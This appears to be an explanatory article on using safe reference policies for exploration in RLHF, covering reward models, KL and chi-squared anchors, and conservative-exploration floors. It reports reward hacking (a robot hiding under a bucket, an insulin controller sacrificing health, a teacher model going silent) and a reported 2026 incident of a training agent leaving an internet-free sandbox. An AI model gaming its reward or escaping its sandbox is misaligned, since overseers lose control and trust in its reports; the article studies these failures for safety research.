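# Safe reference policies as a source of exploration in reinforcement learning from human feedback

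## Learning from comparisons, and why the learner must explore

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting. It tries something, receives a number (the reward), and shifts towards whatever earned more. Someone has to write the rule that produces the reward, and for many tasks nobody knows how. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, replaces the written rule with people's judgements. People compare two pieces of behaviour and say which they prefer, a model learns to predict their choices, and the program uses the model's predictions as its reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled this up to large neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. It is hard to write a reward for backflips by hand, but they taught a simulated one-legged robot to do them in less than an hour, using 900 comparisons.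 Developers of language models have since adopted the same method.

A program that learns from people's comparisons must try things before it knows what people want. Its early attempts may do damage, and they may be too poor to be worth a person's time to judge. One proposal is to let a reference policy, a fixed way of behaving that people already trust, supply some of the behaviour.

### A robot in a tomato garden

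*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small test worlds, one of which is enough to introduce the vocabulary. In it, a robot moves one cell at a time around a grid of at most 10 by 10 cells, for up to 100 steps. Some cells hold tomato plants. The robot waters a plant by walking onto it, and at every step each plant has a 3% chance of drying out. The designer wants the plants to stay wet.

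The *state* is where the robot stands and which plants are wet; an *action* is a move in one of four directions. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and it is this rule that training changes. One complete run of a policy is a *trajectory*, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots)$. The *return* of a trajectory is the total reward along it,

$$r(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

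where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less (at $\gamma = 1$ they all count equally). Language models fit the same scheme, as Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) set out in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*: the state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of one), and a trajectory is a whole response.

In the garden, the robot earns reward for every tomato that *looks* watered. This is a *proxy reward*, a hand-written or learned reward that stands in for what people want and may be wrong. Here it is deliberately wrong, because one cell contains a bucket that ends up over the robot's head when it enters, making every plant look watered to it. The robot earns the maximum reward at each step it stays there, while the plants dry out. If nobody waters the garden again, a wet plant has a $0.97^{100}$ chance,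 about 5%, of staying wet for the full 100 steps.

*Reward hacking* means scoring high on the proxy while doing badly on the true objective. Leike and colleagues measured it with a second function, hidden from the robot, that counts the plants that are actually wet. They trained two standard algorithms on this and similar worlds, for a million steps each. Both became good at collecting the visible reward but did poorly on the hidden measure, as one should expect, since neither algorithm uses that measure. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) includes the garden among its tests for agents built on language models.

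The same failure occurs in more practical settings. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a simulated insulin controller whose proxy reward prioritized reducing the cost of treatment. The best policy under that proxy sacrificed the patient's health to save money. In the paper's traffic simulation, the proxy was mean speed, and the self-driving cars kept it high by blocking an on-ramp so that other cars couldn't merge. The paper counts a proxy as misspecified when its best policy earns less true return than the best policy under the true reward. Learned rewards have this problem too. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) notes that language models often pad their answers with pleasing but irrelevant words because the reward model gives them high scores.

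### The training loop

RLHF tries to get around the hand-written proxy by asking people about behaviour they can see. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes the loop as four phases that repeat:

1. Run the current policy (at the very start, a random one) and store its trajectories without any reward attached.
2. Pick pairs from the store and ask a person which of the two is better.
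3. Fit a reward model to all the answers so far.
4. Train the policy, with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, to earn more of the predicted reward. Then go back to the first phase.

Christiano and colleagues ran these phases side by side, so the policy kept changing while answers came in. They showed people clips of one to two seconds rather than whole trajectories. A person could prefer either clip, call them equal, or decline to compare them, and typically took three to five seconds to decide. On eight simulated robotics tasks, a learner given 700 answers performed nearly as well as one trained directly on the true reward. On Atari games, the learner needed 5,500 answers and its results were less consistent.

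Collecting labels throughout training matters. When Christiano and colleagues collected them only at the beginning, the learner did badly because the reward model had been trained only on the behavior of an early, clumsy policy. As the policy improves, it soon reaches situations where the reward model's predictions are little better than guesses, yet it is still trained to maximize them. In Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never scored, so the rally went on indefinitely.

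### From choices to a reward

Fitting a reward to choices requires some assumption about how the two are related. Nearly everyone uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the chance of preferring one trajectory is a logistic function of the difference in true return:

$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-(r(\tau_1) - r(\tau_2))\right)}$$

The formula works like the Elo rating in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. The middle column below gives the formula's values for three differences. The right-hand column adjusts these values as Christiano and colleagues did, by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time because they misclick and lose concentration even when the right answer is obvious.

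| Difference in return | P(first preferred) | With 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.95 |

Fitting the reward model means choosing the reward function that makes people's actual answers as probable as possible, by minimizing the sum of $-\log P(\text{answer given})$ over the labelled pairs. The adjustment for random answers has a large effect on this sum, though it looks minor in the table. Suppose the model predicts a reward difference of 10 in favour of one trajectory and the person picks the other. That answer adds about 10 to the loss under the plain formula, but only about 3 with the adjustment. A careless click on an easy pair therefore distorts the fitted reward much less.

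The formula uses only differences in return, so adding a constant to every trajectory's return changes no prediction, and comparisons can't determine the absolute level of the reward. (Christiano and colleagues shifted the learned reward to have a mean of zero.) The formula also ties the units of reward to how reliably people pick the better trajectory. If the garden's return is one point per wet plant per step, without discounting, then keeping one plant wet for ten extra steps makes a difference of 10. The formula then predicts that a person would pick the worse trajectory about once in 22,000 comparisons, which is absurdly rare. A reward fitted to real answers would have a much smaller scale.

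The model also assumes that people can perceive what they are judging. In the tomato example, the clips should show the garden itself, not the view from inside the bucket. Christiano and colleagues removed the standard reward's penalty on large torques (twisting forces at the joints) from their simulated robot tasks because a viewer cannot see torque.

### Two choices that go by the name of exploration

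*Exploration* means trying behaviour whose value is uncertain in order to learn about it. In ordinary reinforcement learning this involves one decision, because the reward arrives as soon as the program acts. In RLHF, acting and receiving a judgement are separate events, and researchers use "exploration" both for choosing which behaviour to run and for choosing which of the resulting pairs to show a person.

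To choose which pairs to show people, Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different resamplings of the answers, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and kept the pairs on which the models disagreed most. They call this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random. Any selection rule, however good, can only choose among trajectories that some policy has already produced, so if no run ever reaches the far corner of the garden, no pair will show a watered plant there.

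Labelling a pair also takes a person a few seconds, whereas running a behaviour takes computing time and, outside a simulator, can have real consequences.

Xie and colleagues show that passive exploration, in which the learner samples from its current policy and relies on chance for variety, can fail badly. They construct a problem with only two possible responses, where the starting model gives the better one very little probability. The learner samples both members of each pair from its current policy, and a penalty with weight $\beta$ discourages it from moving away from the starting model. For up to $\frac{1}{2}\exp(1/(8\beta))$ rounds, there is a fixed chance, which does not shrink as $\beta$ does, that every policy the learner produces is clearly worse than the best one. At $\beta = 0.01$, this is about 134,000 rounds of choosing between two options. The construction is a worst case,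 and real language models have many acceptable responses to find, but the mechanism is general because people cannot express a preference for a response that never appears.

Good labels sometimes make up for poor exploration by the policy. In the racing game Enduro, random driving seldom overtakes another car, so a learner trained on the game's score has little to learn from. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, human judges tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, and the learner trained on their answers beat the one trained on the score. This works when some early attempts get partway to success, because a judge comparing two cars that are both stuck at the start has no reason to prefer either.

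### The cold start

The difficulty is worst at the beginning, before the policy has learned anything. Christiano and colleagues took their first clips from a randomly initialized network and asked for labels most often early on. For the Atari games, they also trained the reward model on the first batch of labels before the policy started learning from it, to lower the risk that the policy would settle irreversibly into bad behavior.

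This *cold start* involves two problems. One is that early trajectories may be harmful. Leike and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that should not hit itself or nearby objects, or exceed a safe torque, and they ask how it could respect those limits while it is still learning what its actions do. The usual exploration methods add random actions, which are not guaranteed to be safe. In another of their test worlds, a robot that is not waterproof has to cross an island, and it counts as behaving properly only if it stays out of the water during training too.

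The other is that early trajectories may all be poor. Two random walks through the tomato garden leave it about equally dry, so the difference in return is near zero and, by the Bradley–Terry formula, the person's answer is close to a coin toss. Christiano and colleagues saw something similar in Atari games where points are rare. Both clips fairly often scored zero, and the simulated judge then declared a tie. They add that ties never made up a large majority of their data, and that a tie still gives the reward model some information as long as ties are not too common. Their learners did improve from random starts, so the cold start need not prevent learning, at least in a simulator, where the program can fall over any number of times without harm.

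Solving one of these problems does not solve the other. A robot that stands still in the garden breaks nothing, but comparing two recordings of it teaches a person nothing about how to water tomatoes. A robot that drives through the plants is useless as a gardener, yet its recording could make a very clear comparison with almost any other.

Language models have an easier start than robots because RLHF usually begins with a model already trained on a lot of text and on examples of good answers, so its first responses are mostly sensible. But the gap Xie and colleagues point to remains wherever the best response is one the starting model would almost never give.

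### Why behaviour during training matters

When a learner acts on the real world during training, its actions along the way matter as well as its final policy. In many simulated tasks, the final policy is almost all that matters, and it can be tested before it is used. A robot that learns in a workshop, however, shares the workshop with people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained their insulin controllers in a simulator. A controller that learned on a real patient would choose that patient's doses throughout training, including the wrong doses it learned from.

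Language models seemed to be an exception when they only wrote drafts, since a bad draft does little harm if only a paid judge reads it. Agents built on these models also use tools, including during training. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run reached a public chatbot service from an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It was the company's second training pause of the year, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026).

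The direct effects seem to have been trivial. The agent sent at least 20 queries, one of which asked for the capital of France, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries*. The response is more worrying. A human reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but the run did not stop automatically, as it should have, and more than two hours passed before somebody stopped it by hand. OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, with tighter security and no internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI has said that it will not resume training the model from that run, so there will be no finished policy to test. Whether or not human comparisons played any part in the run, such a test could not have prevented what happened, because it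 happened during training.

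## What a safe reference policy is and the jobs it can do

A *reference policy* is a fixed policy that exists before training begins and helps to train a new one. In the tomato garden, it might be an older robot that waters half the plants and never goes near the bucket. People know roughly what the old robot does, but they know less about what a new robot will do early in training. Calling the reference policy *safe* adds the claim that it meets some safety requirement. Researchers use the word for at least four different requirements, and a policy can meet one of them while failing the others.

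### Five jobs

The old robot could help to train a new one in five ways:

- It can supply the *starting weights*. The new robot begins as a copy of the old one's neural network, and training changes the copy.
- It can be an *anchor*, which means that the new robot pays a penalty for behaving differently from the old one.
- It can be a *source of trajectories*. The old robot does some runs of its own, and people judge these along with the new robot's.
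- It can be the *opponent* in comparisons, so that every pair a person sees contains one run from each robot.
- It can be a *fallback* that takes over when the designer doesn't trust the new robot to do well enough.

A reference policy used as starting weights, an anchor or a fallback changes what the new robot does in the garden. If the policy is instead a source of trajectories or an opponent, it changes what people compare, and the robot's behavior stays the same until it learns from their answers.

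One policy often does several of these jobs. Developers of language models call the early training on examples of good answers *supervised fine-tuning*. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the resulting model typically serves as both the starting point for learning from preferences and the anchor. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used their reference policies as opponents, and in three of their four tasks they also copied the reference's weights into the learner at the start of every round. In the fourth, a small tomato garden, they started from random weights because they wanted to study reward hacking, and a learner that began as a copy of the reference did not hack the proxy reward even without a penalty.

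### Where reference policies come from

The references in those four tasks came from different sources. For pandemic lockdowns, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained a network to imitate a mixture of strategies that governments had used, which is about as close as a simulation can get to "the policy now in use". For insulin and traffic, the "expert" was a rule, and a network was trained to copy it from very little data. The insulin network imitated a handful of demonstrations by a hand-written control rule, and the traffic network imitated a few runs of the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula designed to mimic human driving.

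The garden's reference policy learned from the true reward, but in a garden with only a few of the tomatoes. Nobody has the true reward outside an experiment, so this policy is best seen as a stand-in for a policy that is competent at a smaller task.

### The anchor and its dilemma

An anchored learner maximizes its proxy return minus a charge for moving away from the reference:

$$\max_\pi \; J_{\hat r}(\pi) - \beta \, F(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

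Here $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the average return of policy $\pi$ under the proxy reward $\hat r$, $F$ measures how far $\pi$ diverges from the reference, and $\beta$ sets the price. For language models, $F$ is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

which is zero when the two policies agree and grows when the learner often gives responses $y$ that the reference hardly ever gives. The charge is there to limit reward hacking, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

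Choosing $\beta$ is difficult. As Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain, a large $\beta$ keeps the learner close to the reference, so a mediocre reference produces a mediocre learner. A small $\beta$ lets the learner optimize the proxy more freely, which may lead back to reward hacking.

For single responses there is an exact solution, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. The best policy takes the reference's probabilities and multiplies each by an exponential of the reward, then rescales so that they sum to one:

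$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \, \exp\!\left(\hat r(y)/\beta\right)$$

To see how bad the dilemma can get, suppose a reference model has three possible answers to a question. It gives a passable answer 98.9% of the time, an excellent one 1% of the time, and one padded with pleasing nonsense 0.1% of the time. The proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2, because the reward model scores padding too highly, while the true rewards are 0, 1 and −1.

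| $\beta$ | Passable | Excellent | Padded | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference itself | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| 1 | 96.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 88.5% | 6.6% | 4.9% | 0.02 |
| 0.29 | 43% | 14% | 43% | −0.29 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 6% | 90% | −0.84 |

The probability of the excellent answer never rises above 14%, and by then the padded answer has a probability of 43%. Even the best possible $\beta$ (about 0.64) gives an average true reward of only 0.024, compared with 1 for an excellent answer every time. No setting of $\beta$ helps much because the fault is in the proxy, which is why Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues try to repair the proxy instead of looking for a better penalty. The formula also shows that an answer with zero probability under the reference stays at zero whatever its reward, which can exclude the best answer as well as terrible ones.

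The trade-off is much milder with a better proxy or a better reference. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) examined a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, but still constrains it to stay close to the reference policy. Weakening this constraint generally improved performance, up to a point, for both models tested.

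Some developers move the anchor during training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that in long runs the penalty can come to dominate, so that the policy hardly changes any more. As a remedy, it occasionally replaces the reference with a recent copy of the learner. In the experiments of *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), such resets did better than either using a lower $\beta$ from the start or shrinking $\beta$ on a schedule. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) notes that other recipes for training reasoning models have no KL penalty. These may be good ways to train, but after a few resets the anchor is no longer the policy that people trusted at the outset, and the penalty sets no fixed limit on how far the learner can end up from that policy.

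### Close in actions, far apart in states

A penalty on actions can also be small when the harm is large. Suppose an insulin controller gives slightly less insulin than the reference at every step, because the proxy reward includes the cost of treatment. The two policies are nearly indistinguishable at any one step, but over thousands of steps the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use this example to argue that the penalty should apply to the states a policy reaches as well as the actions it takes in them. They compare *occupancy measures*, which give the share of time, discounted as before, that each policy spends in each combination of state and action.

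Their argument starts from how designers choose proxies. Average speed is a sensible proxy for good traffic as long as people drive normally, and it stops being one when cars park on the on-ramp. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore assume only that the proxy and the true reward have some positive correlation $\rho$ over the states and actions that the reference visits. From this they prove a lower bound on the learner's true improvement over the reference:

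$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Each $\Delta$ is the learner's average reward minus the reference's, and each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that reward under the reference. The $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) term measures how far apart the two occupancy measures are. If the correlation is 0.8, the learner's proxy reward is one standard deviation above the reference's, and $\chi^2$ is 2, then the learner's true reward is at least 0.19 standard deviations above the reference's. If $\chi^2$ is 4 instead, the bound is −0.25, so the learner's true reward may be lower than the reference's.

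The choice of $\chi^2$ over KL matters when the learner does something the reference almost never does. If a behaviour is a million times likelier under the learner, the KL penalty grows with the logarithm of that ratio, about 14, while the $\chi^2$ penalty grows with the ratio itself. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls slowly as its size grows, some policies can get arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the base model. The reward models measured in the paper looked light-tailed, so this is more a concern for future reward models than for present ones.

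In the insulin simulator, where scores are negative and higher is better, the reference scored −72.6 thousand and a learner with no penalty scored −599 thousand. With the usual KL penalty on actions, the learner scored −73.4 thousand, no better than the reference. With the $\chi^2$ penalty on states and actions, it scored −47.6 thousand, close to the −43.4 thousand of a learner trained on the true reward. The $\chi^2$ penalty helped less in the pandemic task, where the reference scored −12.26, the learner with the action penalty −12.20, the learner with the $\chi^2$ penalty −11.17, and the learner trained on the true reward −2.65. In the traffic task, learners with either kind of penalty scored well above the reference. Laidlaw and colleagues report each penalty at the strength that gave the highest true reward, which a designer in the field could not measure. For a chatbot that gives one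 response and stops, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent, but they expect this to change as language models hold longer conversations and use tools.

Their proof requires that the learner enter only states the reference policy could enter, and take only actions the reference could take there. This condition limits every anchor of this sort. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) explain in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that the assumed correlation covers only what the reference visits, so the true reward could be arbitrarily bad anywhere else. They train the learner against the worst true reward that fits the correlation and report better worst-case results than Laidlaw's method, but their guarantee needs the same condition.

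### Four meanings of "safe"

In one sense, a policy is "safe" if its expected return is at least some minimum. Laidlaw and colleagues set that minimum at the reference policy's own true return. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimized for the proxy has a lower true return than the reference, since the designer might then have done better to keep the reference. The reference always passes this test because it can't do worse than itself, so people have to judge separately whether its return is acceptable.

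"Safe" can also mean that a policy keeps average harm within set limits. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates helpfulness from one or more measures of harmlessness. The learner maximizes helpfulness while keeping its average score on each harmlessness measure at or above a threshold. The amount by which a policy exceeds a threshold is its *constraint margin*. Every policy the algorithm runs must meet the thresholds, including slightly altered policies run only to collect data. The paper assumes a known starting policy with a positive constraint margin for every threshold.

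People outside the field probably take "safe" to mean something stricter, that no trajectory is harmful. *PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) counts a trajectory as safe enough if its total cost is below a limit, but its goal for the trained policy is that the *average* cost be below that limit. Suppose the limit is 25, and nine runs in ten have a cost of zero while the tenth has a cost of 200. The average is 20, so the policy meets the goal even though one run in ten has a cost eight times the limit.

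This policy is the obvious hard case for any requirement on averages, and it may also meet a minimum return requirement. A designer can tighten the requirement on averages by scoring each run 1 if harmless and 0 if harmful, then requiring an average of at least 0.999. That still allows up to one harmful run in a thousand. Tests can't establish that a policy never does harm, either. A policy that does harm in 1% of its runs has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 test runs without a harmful one.

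People may also trust a policy because it imitates someone they trust, such as a careful driver or a good doctor. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that this trust need not carry over from the demonstrator to the imitator. An imitator trained on limited data can't rule out everything the demonstrator would never do, especially in new situations, so it gives such actions some small probability. A learner anchored to the imitator can then seek them out. If the imitator does something with probability $p$, a learner that does it every time has a divergence from the imitator of only $\log(1/p)$. A divergence limit of 10 nats therefore allows the learner to always do something the imitator would do about once in 22,000 times.

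Cohen and colleagues tried this on a language model. The learner played a teacher in a written conversation, an untuned model called Mixtral played the student, and the reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. Mixtral was also the reference policy, with a total divergence allowance of 10 or 20 per conversation. The learner found that when it said nothing, the student said nothing back, and an empty reply reliably scored 0.5 out of 1. With the allowance of 20, most of the divergence came in the first few turns, after which staying silent added very little. An automated judge preferred the original model's teaching 89% of the time. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps saying nothing to a student, so the learner probably diverged much more from human behavior than from the model that imitated it. The experiment is small, and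 their theorem concerns an idealized predictor that nobody can build, but I see no reason why a larger model would avoid this problem.

A policy that is safe only in familiar situations is also hard to classify under the other meanings of safety. Chen's averages cover a fixed distribution of starting situations, and a policy that meets its thresholds there may miss them elsewhere. The garden reference, which learned in a garden with few tomatoes, is a mild example, and a cloned driver trained only on dry roads would be a worse one.

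A policy can also be safe because it does nothing. A chatbot that refuses every request will score well on harmlessness, but it would fall below any reasonable floor on helpfulness. Used as a strong anchor, it would teach the learner to refuse as well. In some settings doing nothing is also harmful, since a controller that never gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes will kill the patient.

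Some reference policies are not presented as safe. Verma and colleagues start from a robot-control policy that earns high reward, sometimes while acting unsafely, and use comparisons to make it safer. Their anchor is meant to preserve the policy's skill, and performance collapsed when they removed the part of the training that imitates good recorded runs. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call their reference policy safe, but their method needs it only to provide a useful comparison, and they report good results even with a randomly initialized one.

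### Adding runs is not replacing them

Suppose a learner makes 200 runs for people to judge, and 10% of its runs do harm. The expected number of harmful runs is 20. Adding 200 runs from a reference policy that never does harm gives people a more varied set to compare and halves the share of harmful runs, but the expected number is still 20 because the learner still makes its 200 runs.

| Learner runs | Reference runs | Expected harmful runs | Share of all runs |
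|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 20 | 10% |
| 200 | 200 | 20 | 5% |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 5% |

Reference runs reduce the number of harmful runs only if they replace learner runs. Adding them to the learner's runs can lower the percentage that are harmful without lowering the number. If the reference did harm in 1% of its runs, adding 200 of them would raise the total from 20 to 22. But replacing learner runs gives the learner half as many chances to try something the reference wouldn't.

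One method that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested added reference runs to the learner's own. In each round, it sampled up to 200 runs from the learner, pooled them with reference runs, and chose pairs from the whole pool for labelling. Better comparisons may improve the reward model, which may lead the learner to do less harm in later rounds. That benefit depends on the learning going well, and it can't make earlier runs safer.

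Even replacing every labelled run may prevent little harm, because the learner also acts in runs that nobody labels. In these experiments, the algorithm that trained the policy made its own runs, separate from those used for comparisons. In the tomato garden, the main method used 19 learner runs per round for labelling. Training the policy took 100 iterations with a batch size of 1,000, or about 1,000 full runs if the batch size counts steps. These runs were simulated, so they hurt nobody. In a real garden, if 10% of runs caused harm, replacing all 19 labelled runs would prevent about 2 harmful runs and leave about 100.

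## Falling back on the reference policy to keep a performance floor

Replacing only the runs that people label leaves the learner in control of all its other runs. A fallback covers those too, because an algorithm decides before each run whether the learner or the reference policy will act. *Conservative exploration* algorithms do this to enforce a *performance floor*, a requirement that the learner do no worse than a set fraction of the reference policy's return. Researchers designed most of these algorithms for learners that observe a numerical reward, and enforcing the floor is harder when the learner has only people's comparisons.

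### A budget for bad episodes

Earlier researchers had worked out the idea for simple problems in which an action has no lasting effects. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, extended it to problems where actions change the state. The simpler of their two versions is for tasks that divide into *episodes*, which are runs of fixed length from the same starting state. Before each episode, the algorithm goes through four steps:

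1. A standard learning algorithm proposes a policy.
2. Using the data so far, the algorithm computes a lower bound on the proposal's expected return, low enough that the true value is very probably above it.
3. It adds this to the lower bounds for all earlier episodes and compares the total with $(1-\alpha)$ times what the reference would have earned over the same number of episodes.
4. If the total is high enough, it runs the proposal. Otherwise it runs the reference. It learns from the new data either way.

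With $V(\pi)$ for the expected return of one episode under policy $\pi$, the floor after $k$ episodes is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} V(\pi_j) \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\, k\, V(\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of the reference's return that the designer is willing to give up.

Suppose the reference earns 10 per episode, $\alpha$ is 0.1, and a proposed policy is known only to earn at least 0. The floor requires an average of 9, so each reference episode adds 1 to a budget. An episode of the proposed policy might earn nothing, which would use up 9. Nine reference episodes therefore offset one exploratory episode, and the ten together earn at least 90, which is 90% of the 100 the reference would earn over ten episodes.

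The learner needs fewer reference episodes to offset each exploratory one as it gathers data and the lower bound rises. The table gives the number needed for a reference policy that receives a reward of 10.

| $\alpha$ | Proposal earns at least 0 | At least 5 | At least 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | 9 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 1.5 | 0 |

The learner that proposes policies is *optimistic*. It considers every version of the world that fits the data and picks the policy that would earn the most reward in the most favourable one. The lower bound on a policy's performance comes from the least favourable version. These two versions differ widely where little is known, so the policies that would teach the learner most tend to have low lower bounds, which makes them harder to try without risking the performance floor.

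Garcelon and colleagues set the floor on the expected return of the policies that the algorithm has run. They also considered a floor on the rewards the learner actually receives, but even the best possible policy can miss such a floor through bad luck. An unlucky learner can meet the expected-return floor and still earn less than 90% of what the reference would have earned.

The fallback adds little regret in the long run. *Regret* is the total value lost during learning, compared with following the best policy from the start. Garcelon and colleagues proved that their learner's regret grows with the square root of time, as it does without the floor, so a hundred times as many steps bring only about ten times the regret. In the episodic version, the number of episodes that use the reference policy grows only logarithmically.

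The version for continuing tasks was tested on a simulated stockroom with space for six items, where a manager decides each month how many to order. The reference was a simple ordering rule that earned 0.565 per month on average, against 0.603 for the best policy. The conservative learner began by following the reference, then alternated between the reference and its own proposals, and eventually behaved like the unconstrained learner. It always met the floor, while the unconstrained learner was below it for a significant part of the first 15,000 steps, especially when $\alpha$ was small. This was an easy case for a fallback, because following the reference still earned 94% of the maximum.

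### Knowing what the reference earns

The arithmetic above assumes that the reference policy's return is known. Garcelon and colleagues think this is reasonable, since the reference is often the policy a company already uses and has records for. Without such records, the algorithm has to use a high estimate of the return the reference would have achieved and a low estimate of the return from the episodes in which it was used.

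This can stop the budget from growing at all. Suppose we can tell from the data only that the reference earns between 9 and 11 per episode. The floor is then 0.9 × 11 = 9.9 per episode, while each reference episode counts for only 9, so even the reference seems to fall short. The budget starts to grow once the range is narrower than about 10 ± 0.53. If returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 3, an ordinary 95% interval is that narrow after about 125 episodes. Garcelon and colleagues call this approach very pessimistic and suggest better ones may exist.

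A percentage floor also depends on where zero is on the reward scale. In the insulin simulator described earlier, the reference scored −72.6 thousand. Ninety percent of that is −65.3 thousand, a higher score, so the reference itself would fall below the floor. Adding a constant to every return can remove the negative numbers, but it also changes how strict the floor is. If the designer adds 100 to every return in the first example, the reference earns 110 and the floor is 99, which allows a drop of 11 per episode instead of 1.

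The lower bound on the learner's return is harder to get than the reference's return. Garcelon's method estimates how every action changes every state, which is practical only in small environments. Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, avoid this by reusing old runs. If a new policy is twice as likely to produce a certain run as the policies used so far, that run counts double in the estimate of the new policy's return. A cap on these weights stops a few unusual runs from dominating the estimate. The method needs the policies to overlap, because old runs contain no evidence about an action that no earlier policy took. Assuming a limit on how much the policies can differ, Daoudi and colleagues prove that the learner stays at or above the floor with high probability and that the floor adds only a logarithmic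 term to its regret.

In practice, the proven bounds were too loose. On a standard test in which a weak car must rock its way up a hill, Daoudi and colleagues capped the uncertainty at a value they chose by hand, because the learner was otherwise so cautious that it needed more than 5,000 iterations. With the cap, the learner never fell below the floor, which was half the reference's return. For neural networks, they replaced the proven bounds with approximate ones, so the floor was no longer guaranteed. A learner balancing a simulated pole stayed very close to the reference early on, when an ordinary learner did much worse. On two simulated walking and running robots, the learner stayed at or above the floor most of the time, but they had to make the condition stricter than the intended floor because the estimates of return were too high.

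Daoudi and colleagues add that the references in these robot experiments were "safe and informative", so their runs also helped the learner improve faster. The budget only requires the reference to be safe. In the tomato garden, an old robot that always waters the same three plants would earn a steady return and build up a budget. But its runs would contain no evidence about the far corner, so they would not reduce how much of the budget the learner's first trips there use up.

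### A floor in every episode

The algorithm can save up its budget. After 90 reference episodes in the first example, it could run ten worthless episodes in a row and still meet the floor. That may be fine for a shop, which can offset a bad month with nine good ones. But if each episode treats a different patient, good results for the first 90 patients don't help the next ten.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, therefore require the expected return of *every* episode to be at least a fixed value $\gamma$, with high probability, so high returns in earlier episodes can't make up for a later shortfall. They give two algorithms for exploring under this rule. A reference policy that earns 10, with a floor of 9, illustrates both.

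One algorithm, EpsMix, randomly picks either the learner's policy or the reference at the start of each episode. If the learner's policy might earn 0, EpsMix runs it with a probability of 10% and the reference otherwise, for an expected return of at least 9. Over many episodes, this is the same one-in-ten rate that the budget allowed. However, every patient faces the same 10% risk, whereas a saved budget can put all the risk on a few patients. A patient who gets the untested policy may still do very badly, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the policy picked for an episode can fall below the floor.

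The other algorithm, StepMix, starts each episode with the reference policy and switches to the learner partway through. Suppose an episode has ten steps, the reference earns a reward of 1 at each step, and the learner might earn nothing. If the reference acts for the first nine steps, the episode earns at least 9 whatever the learner does in the last. StepMix switches earlier as the lower bounds on the learner's return rise. Early in training, the learner therefore explores only from states that the reference reaches.

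Li and colleagues prove that StepMix keeps to the floor with high probability and that its regret is at most of the order

$$\sqrt{H^3SAK} \;+\; H^3S^2A \;+\; H^3SA\,\Delta_0\left(\frac{1}{\kappa^2}+\frac{S}{\kappa}\right),$$

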